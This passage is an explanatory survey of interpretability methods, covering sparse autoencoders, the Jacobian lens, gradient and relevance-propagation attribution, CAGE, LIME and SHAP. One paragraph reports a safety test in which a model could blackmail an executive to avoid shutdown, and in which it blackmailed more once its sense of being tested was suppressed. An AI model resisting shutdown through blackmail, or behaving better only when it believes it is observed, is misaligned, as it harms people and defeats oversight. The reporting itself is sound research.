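In the two-neuron example, praise with a strength of 5 gives the activation vector (3, 4). An SAE that has learned all three directions could rebuild this vector as 5 × praise, or as 3 × legal text + 4 × DNA. Both have zero error, but the penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training pushes the SAE towards the first. That reconstruction is usually right if features rarely occur together, but it would be wrong for a legal document about DNA.

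A researcher or another language model names a direction by reading the texts that activate it most. In 2023 and 2024, researchers working on small models found directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and others then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Researchers have also linked such directions into diagrams of a computation, called attribution graphs.

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered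 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions.

They then trained SAEs on real language models with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description predicts when a direction is active, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's output. In one of these baselines, training could still change each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8, so training could determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. Still, if an SAE can score this well with little freedom to learn its directions, a good score is weak evidence that the directions are the model's own.

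The benchmarks have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite. Scores on two of them could worsen as an SAE trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also compared four similar SAEs and found that only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to whether an SAE finds the true features.

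Korznikov and colleagues also list papers from 2025 that found SAEs performed badly in practical applications and gave different results from different random starting points. If an SAE's "praise" direction is active on the film review, the model itself may not use that direction, even if the label fits the texts that activate it. This evidence doesn't show that every SAE feature is meaningless.

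### Verbalizable representations

A newer method interprets internal vectors by the words they make a model likely to produce. A language model keeps one running vector per token, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns this vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. It is unreliable in early layers, where the model represents information in a different format.

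Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here, it shows how much a small change in each number of a layer's vector changes each number of the final vector, at the same token or a later one. They average this table over a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to any one prompt. To read a vector, they multiply it by the averaged table and apply the usual final matrix, which gives a ranked list of words that the vector would typically make the model more likely to produce, now or later. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) contrasts this map, which is derived from the model, with the logit lens's fixed map and the trained map of a third method, the tuned lens.

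Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

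In the layers where the lens works, about 25 word directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the vectors. Yet they seem to affect the model's answers more than the rest of the vector does. In a second set of 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of the middle step into a part made of word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed it 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the relevant word directions fixed.

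The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe and deliberately use some of their brain activity but don't notice most of it, such as the activity that adjusts their posture. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division in what the word directions do. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task was. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

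A word can therefore appear in the lens without affecting the task. The lens can also fail to show information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens.

The lens can also reveal what the output does not. In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. With these and related directions removed, the model wrote that the scenario was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. A list of similar training examples would probably not have revealed this.

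Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is incomplete. It covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and it gives a list of words without showing how they are related. Some of its lists make no sense, and it reveals little in the first third of the layers.

The lens may also reveal little about how the model labelled the film review. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, sparing those for words the model was about to output, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero in the most severe version, but sentiment classification was almost unaffected. If "excellent" appeared in the lens while the model labelled the review, that would therefore be weak evidence that this representation had produced the label.

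## Backpropagation-based methods: gradients and relevance passed back to the input

A word can be active inside a model without affecting the label. Backpropagation-based methods avoid this problem by starting from the label's score, here the score for "positive", and working backwards through every layer to the tokens. At each step, they calculate how much the units below affected the units above.

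The main argument for these methods is that a backward pass follows the whole computation. Attention weights cover only one of the routes by which "great" can reach the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that in some networks with attention, a token can also influence the result through the memory cell and recurrent state. A gradient includes all these routes. It also leaves out active units that have no effect on the output near the current input, because nothing passes back through them. The score therefore depends on the function the model computes, not on a researcher's guess about which part of the model matters.

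It is also quick to compute, because one forward pass and one backward pass score every token, while deleting tokens one at a time takes a new run of the model for each.

### The gradient as a score

The simplest score for input feature i is the gradient of the model's output M(x) with respect to that feature:

rᵢ = ∂M(x)/∂xᵢ

The idea of using gradients to measure importance comes from linear models, where each feature has a coefficient that researchers read as its importance. In a network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. The *chain rule* gives the gradient by multiplying the slopes of the steps along each path from the feature to the output and adding up the products.

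The function f = min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 stands for "great" and x2 for "love", has three steps:

- z = 1 − x1 − x2
- h = max(0, z)
- f = 1 − h

The second step is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. At the inputs 0.3 and 0.4, z is 0.3, so the three slopes for x1 are −1, 1 and −1, and the gradient is their product, 1. For the film review, both inputs are 1 and z is −1. The ReLU's slope is therefore 0, and so is the gradient for both "great" and "love".

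These zeros are correct, because a tiny change to either word would leave f at 1, but they don't explain why f is 1 and not 0. This is called the saturation problem, and it also affects real networks. Lyu and colleagues note that many networks use S-shaped functions, such as the sigmoid, which flatten out when their input is large.

Because the model represents each token as a vector, the token's gradient is a vector too. Researchers often reduce this gradient to one score by adding up the absolute values of its numbers or taking its length. Either way, the score loses the sign, so it can't show whether the token is evidence for or against "positive".

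Gradients can also measure the effect of a concept, such as colour or gender, rather than a single token. TCAV (Kim et al., 2018) measures how the output changes as a layer's representation moves in the direction of a concept.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Even without saturation, a gradient measures how the output responds to a change in a feature, not how much the feature contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts a person's capital after ten years from two investments:

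C = 1.05 x1 + 10 x2

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment is the better place for the next euro. But if the person has put 1,000 euros in the first and 20 in the second, the first contributes 1,050 euros to the total and the second only 200.

*Gradient × input* measures the contribution in this sense by multiplying each gradient by the feature's value:

rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂M(x)/∂xᵢ

For a token, this is the dot product of its vector and its gradient, which keeps the sign. Multiplying by the input doesn't help with saturation, however, and both scores for the film review are still 0.

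The scores can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). When x is just below 10, gradient × input gives x a score of 0. When x is just above 10, the slope is 1 and the score is slightly more than 10, even though the output is barely above 0. The unit's constant, −10, gets its own score, which cancels nearly all of the jump, but a heat map of the input would not show that score.

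### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is *integrated gradients*. A user first chooses a baseline input x′, a neutral input with which to compare the real one. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the film review, the baseline is (0, 0), a review with neither word. The points on the line are (α, α), where f is min(1, 2α). The gradient for "great" is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. The input for "great" changes by 1, so its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation gives "love" 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the amount f rises from the baseline to the review.

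A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points. With ten evenly spaced points on f, the gradient is 1 at the first four and 0 at the rest, if we count the corner at 0.5 as flat. Each word gets 0.4, and the total of 0.8 is too low. With a hundred points, each word gets 0.49. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off.

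For text, they use a baseline in which every token vector is all zeros. No real sentence looks like this, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Whether zero is neutral is disputed, because a different baseline can produce different scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The scores showed that it relied on sensible phrases such as "how many", but also that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry model, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. When the researchers inspected the architecture, they found that the network did treat such atoms identically. This confirmation makes the chemistry case better evidence of faithfulness than the question case.

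Heat maps made with integrated gradients often look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues (2017) blamed rapid small-scale changes in the gradient and proposed *SmoothGrad*, which adds random noise to m copies of the input and averages their scores:

rᵢ = (1/m) · Σₖ r̂ᵢ(x + noiseₖ)

Here r̂ᵢ can be the score from any other gradient method. The averaged maps look cleaner, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the evaluation covered only how readable they were to people. The noise in the original maps might also have accurately reflected an erratic model. SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation by itself. If it averages plain gradients of f around the film review, and the noise on each word has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two inputs would have to fall by more than 1 in total to leave the flat region. That is about seven standard deviations of their summed noise, so the scores would almost certainly stay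 at 0.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

*Propagation methods* replace the chain rule with their own rules. They treat the output as the total *relevance*, divide it among the units in the layer below, and repeat this for each layer down to the input.

Two early methods, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, change only what happens at a ReLU:

| Method | When the backward signal passes through a ReLU |
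|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | The unit's input was positive |
| DeconvNet | The signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | Both are positive |

These rules make cleaner pictures, but they fail on f. Because f = 1 − h, the signal that reaches the hidden unit is always −1. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both block negative signals, so they give "great" and "love" 0 for every input, even inputs such as 0.3 and 0.4, where the ordinary gradient works. This blocking can also make them miss features that count against the prediction. Later research found that both methods partly reconstruct the input regardless of what the model predicts.

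#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts from a conservation principle. The relevance that a unit receives from above must equal the relevance that it passes down. Many rules satisfy this, and a common one is the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + ε)] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. Each unit in the lower layer gets a share of Rⱼ in proportion to what it added to unit j's input. The small number ε, which takes the same sign as the sum, prevents division by a number close to zero.

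Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2, and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1, for a sum of 4. The inputs then get relevances of 1.5, 1 and −0.5, which add up to 2.

Any constant that a unit adds, called its *bias*, counts as another input and receives a share of the relevance. On the film review, the output is 1 − h with h = 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and none reaches the hidden unit or the two words. LRP therefore gives both words a score of 0.

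That is the same result as gradient × input, because the two methods are equivalent in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, as Ancona and colleagues prove for the ε-rule. They found that the rule stops producing meaningful scores with sigmoid units, because it replaces a unit's slope with the unit's output divided by its input. A sigmoid with an input of 0.01 has an output of about 0.5, so this ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25.

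Lyu and colleagues describe tests on text classifiers in which researchers deleted the highest-scoring words first. Accuracy on correctly classified texts fell faster with LRP than with simple gradients or random deletion. This is some evidence that LRP is more faithful than simple gradients, but part of its advantage may come just from multiplying by the input.

#### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the real input and a baseline, which they call a reference, and records how much every unit changed. It then distributes the change in the output over the changes in the inputs, so that the scores add up to the total change in the output.

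To do this, DeepLIFT replaces each slope with a *multiplier*, the change in a step's output divided by the change in its input. The multipliers combine along a path in the same way as slopes in the chain rule. For the film review and the reference (0, 0), the values are:

| | Reference | Review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| z | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f | 0 | 1 | +1 |

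The multiplier from h to f is −1, and from z to h it is −1/−2 = 0.5. From x1 to z it is −1, the weight of x1. The product of all three is 0.5, so "great" gets 0.5, as does "love". The flat region doesn't affect DeepLIFT because DeepLIFT measures the change across that region.

Ancona and colleagues show that several methods differ only in what they use as the slope at each nonlinear unit. The third column of this table gives the value each method uses for the hidden unit of f on the film review.

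| Method | Slope at a nonlinear unit | On the review | "Great", "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Slope at the actual input | 0 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule | Output ÷ input | 0 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT | Change in output ÷ change in input | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Ordinary slope, averaged along the path | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In one set of experiments, DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, with far fewer passes through the network. The two methods can differ, especially in networks that multiply the outputs of units together.

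Neither method settles how to divide credit when features work jointly. For min(x1, x2), which depends on both inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues consider the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, the smaller input, and so does the version of DeepLIFT described here. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues considered the one-sided result a fault, since both inputs are relevant, and added a rule to DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

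#### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Deep Taylor decomposition*, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, also compares the input with a reference, but it looks for one near the actual activations. It treats the relevance of each unit as a function of the units below, and approximates that function by a straight line:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (∂Rⱼ/∂aᵢ) · (aᵢ − āᵢ)

The method takes the derivative at the reference point ā. Suppose a unit's relevance is max(0, a1 + a2 − 1) and its inputs are 2 and 1, so its relevance is 2. The reference point is (1, 0), the nearest point where the relevance reaches zero. Each input is 1 higher than its reference value and the slope is 1, so each gets a relevance of 1. The reference point has to be close to the inputs because a straight-line approximation gets worse with distance.

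Ancona and colleagues object that the method assumes there is no negative evidence and so produces only positive scores. Explaining a review that called a film "great but far too long" would require negative scores too. Lyu and colleagues add that the original evaluation assessed only plausibility.

### The axioms, and whether different models should get the same explanation

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't find a satisfactory experiment. If an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the explanation method, the model or the altered inputs used for the test, and no test they could think of told these apart. They proposed two basic requirements:

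- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every input, the method must give them the same scores.

A third axiom, **completeness**, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, so each score is a portion of that difference. For integrated gradients, completeness also guarantees sensitivity.

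Plain gradients fail the sensitivity test. With x2 fixed at 0, f rises from 0 to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Integrated gradients satisfy all three axioms. Averaging gradients along other paths from the baseline to the input would satisfy them too, but the scores can differ. If "great" changes first and "love" second, "great" gets a score of 1 and "love" gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results hold only within a class of methods fixed in advance by the proof, so integrated gradients still rest on assumptions.

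Implementation invariance is the controversial requirement. DeepLIFT violates it, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with these two networks, where ReLU(x) means max(0, x):

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, with a baseline of zeros, the output is 1, and integrated gradients give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for A, but 2 and −1 for B. LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT if its rule ignores the biases. If the rule counts them, as the ε-rule above does, LRP gives 3 and −1 for both networks, so the objection doesn't apply to every version of LRP.

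Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two sets of weights that compute the same function should give the same scores, because training can arrive at either set depending on accidents such as the starting weights, and explanations shouldn't vary with them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that the scores might otherwise carry information about the network's architecture.

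Lyu and colleagues reject this requirement as a test of faithfulness. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list for every input but work in different ways. One might repeatedly swap neighbouring items, and another might split the list in half and merge the sorted halves. It would be strange to insist that both have the same explanation.

The same thing can happen with f. For non-negative inputs, a program can compute f by checking "great" first and outputting 1 if x1 is at least 1. Otherwise, it reads x2 and outputs min(1, x1 + x2). On the film review, this program stops after "great" and never reads "love", but integrated gradients still give each word 0.5, as implementation invariance requires.

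Scores of 0.5 each are a reasonable description of how the output depends on the input in both programs. But "love" played no part in the second program's prediction, so giving it half the credit is not faithful, and Lyu and colleagues' objection is sound. The objection also limits the claim that a backward pass follows the whole computation. Gradients pass through every step, but the result depends only on the function those steps compute, so it can't distinguish between two ways of computing that function.

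### Transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers. *Transformers*, the networks used in current language models, contain two operations that the older propagation rules handle badly.

The first is the multiplication in attention, where the weight and the vector it multiplies both depend on the input. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the value it multiplies is 4, so the result is 2. Gradient × input gives each a score of 2, for a total of 4. This is twice the result, which breaks LRP's conservation principle. Ancona and colleagues found a similar problem with DeepLIFT in recurrent networks that multiply units together, where its scores were not meaningful and no longer added up to the change in the output.

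An LRP rule for transformers can restore conservation by splitting the relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. A simpler option is to treat the weight as a constant and give all the relevance to the value, but then the scores can't reflect a word's influence on where the attention went. If "not" affected the label mainly by drawing attention away from "great", the simpler rule would miss that effect.

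The second operation is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Doubling the vector before this step doesn't change the result, so the gradient × input scores for the vector's numbers add up to zero and the relevance disappears. Treating the scaling factor as a constant avoids this, again by ignoring part of the computation.

There is sometimes little evidence that such adaptations are faithful. Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended deep Taylor decomposition to transformers in 2021, but Lyu and colleagues point out that their test on sentiment classification compared the scores with words that people had marked as relevant, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Integrated gradients need no special rules for attention, and two groups adapted them, also in 2021, to score interactions between tokens.

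### Attribution over generated text

A sentiment model has one output to explain, while a chatbot may write hundreds of tokens. Lyu and colleagues saw explaining generated text as an open problem for backpropagation-based methods. One approach is to treat each generated token as a separate classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. Any method that scores features for a classifier can then score all the earlier tokens for their effect on the next one.

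To explain an answer in terms of the prompt, researchers usually compute these scores for each token in the answer, keep only the scores for prompt tokens, and add them up. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this discards the influence of generated tokens on each other. If a model works out an intermediate result and then uses it in the answer, the prompt sentence that led to that result may get a very low score.

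Their method, CAGE, keeps these links. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. The scores then form a graph in which influence flows from earlier tokens to later ones. In a small example, a prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model writes an intermediate step followed by an answer:

| | P1 | P2 | Intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|
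| Intermediate step | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The usual approach uses only the first two entries in the bottom row, so P2 seems twice as important as P1. CAGE also passes back the 0.7 that went to the intermediate step, so P1 gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and P2 gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. For a longer text, the formula A(I − A)⁻¹ adds up the influence along every path, where A is the square matrix of all these scores and I is the identity matrix.

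Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two sizes each of the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, working with whole sentences to save computation. They applied it to five existing methods. Two use integrated gradients, and one of those two also multiplies them by attention weights. The other three replace parts of the prompt and measure the effect.

In the first test, the models solved maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. Walker and Ewetz measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 40%. The following figures are averages over the four models, calculated from Walker and Ewetz's results.

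| Base method | Without CAGE | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Context length probing (replacement) | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ReAGent (replacement) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Sentence perturbation (replacement) | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Most of the gain came from two of the replacement methods, and all three losses involved integrated gradients. So the headline figure of 40% overstates how much the graph helps this family. The measure also assumes that the model relied about equally on every relevant sentence, which nobody checked.

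The second test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results, with average improvements of 11% on question-answering and fact-listing tasks and 16% on maths. For Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions, CAGE improved integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412 on one of the two measures (lower is better). Sentence perturbation reached 0.307 with CAGE, but it probably has an advantage because it computes its scores using the same kind of replacement as the test.

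Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show that a sentence in the prompt made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that allowing negative scores made the results unstable.

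## Counterfactual intervention: changing something and watching the prediction

Counterfactual intervention makes a real change and runs the model again, rather than estimating what a tiny change would do to the output, as a gradient does. Lyu and colleagues trace the idea to work on causality in the social sciences, where A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. If hiding "great" in the film review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.60, and nothing else changed, hiding the word must have caused the drop.

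Of the post-hoc families, counterfactual intervention gives the most direct evidence about causes. It doesn't depend on how we interpret attention weights or slopes. Neural networks suit it unusually well because anyone can run the same network, with identical weights, on both versions of a review. Medical researchers have to compare different patients, because a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

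The change can be in the text or inside the network, and in either place a researcher can erase something or replace it.

### Deleting one word at a time

*Leave-one-out* deletes a single feature, runs the model again and records the change. For a model output M and a word i, the simplest version of the score is

rᵢ = M(x) − M(x without i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured a relative change instead. If S is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label, the importance of a word is (S after erasing − S) / S, averaged over the examples that contain it. (Their printed formula subtracts in the other order, but the scores they report have this sign.)

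Li and colleagues compared three networks that classify film reviews. In the most accurate, a bidirectional LSTM, the highest-scoring word was "masterpiece", at 104. In the least accurate, a plain recurrent network, it was "pathetic", at 8.3. They conclude that the LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words, but some of the gap may come from the measure, because dividing by S inflates the scores of a confident model. Erasing a word gives a score of about 103 if the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.35, but only 2.2 if it falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

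Scores can also be negative, which means the model does better without the word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive review, erasing "bonehead" improved the prediction. Such cases help explain why a model makes mistakes.

For min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 stands for "great" and x2 for "love", leave-one-out gives both words 0 because either word alone is enough to keep the output at 1. The plain gradient also gives zeros, but because of saturation. The leave-one-out scores correctly show that neither word was necessary by itself, but they don't explain why the review got a 1. With min(x1, x2), which needs both words, removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so each word gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

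### Sets that flip or preserve a prediction

One solution is to delete several words together. Li and colleagues look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. For the small function, this set is "great" and "love", which leave-one-out can't find.

Testing every set of words is impractical because a text of N words has 2^N subsets, and the hotel reviews in this experiment averaged 120 words. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network to select which words to erase from a review. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of erased words if the label changed and 0 if it didn't, minus a penalty for scattered deletions. For example, changing the label by erasing two words gave a reward of 0.5 before the penalty, compared with 0.25 for erasing four.

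The erased words were often phrases about the aspect of the hotel that the model was rating, such as its rooms or location. The search had to erase fewer words for a model with a memory component than for an LSTM, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory model was better. But the erasing network uses the representations of the model it explains, so it may have just searched better with the memory model. The evidence also consists of a few sample reviews, which mainly show that the explanations look sensible.

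*Anchors* (2018) does the reverse and looks for the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction. For the small function, either "great" or "love" is enough, so there are two equally good answers. Anchors also has to use an approximate search. A third method, DiffMask (2020), trains a classifier on the model's representations to choose which tokens to mask. Lyu and colleagues note that it was more faithful than integrated gradients and other baselines, but only on synthetic tasks.

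### LIME

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For the film review, it works like this:

1. Write the review as a list of 1s, one for each word. A 0 will mean that the word is missing.
2. Make thousands of altered reviews by hiding random sets of words.
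3. Run the model on each altered review and record its probability for "positive".
4. Give each altered review a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a number that sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model to these probabilities. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, and it may use at most K words.

The coefficients of the linear model are the word scores. K keeps the explanation short enough to read, and was 10 in most of the experiments.

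The small function has only four possible masks, so we can fit the linear model exactly. The table shows one fit that weights all four equally and another that gives more weight to reviews closer to the original: 1 if both words are kept, 0.5 if only one is kept and 0.1 if neither is.

| Words present | True output | Equal weights | Closer reviews count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
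| "Great" only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| "Love" only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| *Score for each word* | | *0.5* | *0.2* |

The score depends heavily on the weights. If the review with neither word had a weight of 0, all the remaining outputs would be 1 and both words would score 0, as in leave-one-out. The model does not determine the right neighbourhood, and Lyu and colleagues cite later work that found the choice of neighbourhood to be critical for methods of this kind.

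Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose reasons they could check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most 10 words per review, then counted how many of those words each explanation found. LIME found over 90% for both kinds of model. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. This is the same problem as with "great" and "love", but in models trained on real reviews. The test shows that LIME can find the words a simple model uses, but not that it scores them correctly or works as well on a large network.

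LIME can also expose a bad model. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the researchers had planted the fault, they knew the explanations identified the real cause.

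LIME's main limitation is that it relies on a linear model. Lyu and colleagues point out that if the true boundary between two labels is a circle and the input is inside it, no straight line describes the boundary faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest showing users how well the linear model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the explanation introduces its own uncertainty. Random sampling is an obvious source, since two runs on the same review can use different masks.

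Linear scores may also be harder to apply to new cases than a rule such as "if the review contains 'great', the label is positive". In a study that Lyu and colleagues cite, people predicted a model's decisions on unseen examples more accurately with Anchors than with LIME.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here, the players are the words and the payout is the prediction. For word i, it is

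φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that doesn't include i. n is the number of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The last bracket is the change in the output when word i is added to S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding word i when the words are added in a random order.

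Two words can be added in two orders. If "great" comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1. If it comes second, the output is already 1 and it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and "love" has the same value.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for this way of dividing credit because it is the only one with three properties, among explanations that add up a score for each feature:

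- **Local accuracy.** The scores, plus a constant for the output with no features, add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of 0.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score doesn't fall.

The linear fits in the table above violate local accuracy because they predict 1.25 and 1.07 for the film review when the true output is 1.

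Lundberg and Lee's own method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). One version, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with weights that produce Shapley values. For a text of M words, a mask that keeps k of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. With four words, a mask that keeps one word or three has a weight of 0.25, and a mask that keeps two has 0.125. An almost empty text counts as much as an almost complete one, whereas LIME's weights fall with distance. For the empty and the complete text the weight is infinite, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. With these two constraints, the fit to the small function gives each word 0.5 and the review a total of 1.

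The film review has nine tokens, counting the full stops. Exact Shapley values would require the model's output for all 512 subsets of these tokens, and each extra token doubles that number, so Kernel SHAP fits its regression to a sample of the subsets.

#### What it means for a word to be missing

Most models can't process a review with an undefined gap, so SHAP needs a definition of f(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the words in S. To remove "great", we would average the predictions over everything that could plausibly stand in its place, given the rest of the review. This is hard to compute, so they offer two simplifications:

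1. Assume that features are independent, and fill the gap with values from other texts without checking whether they fit.
2. Assume that the model is also linear, and fill the gap with the average value.

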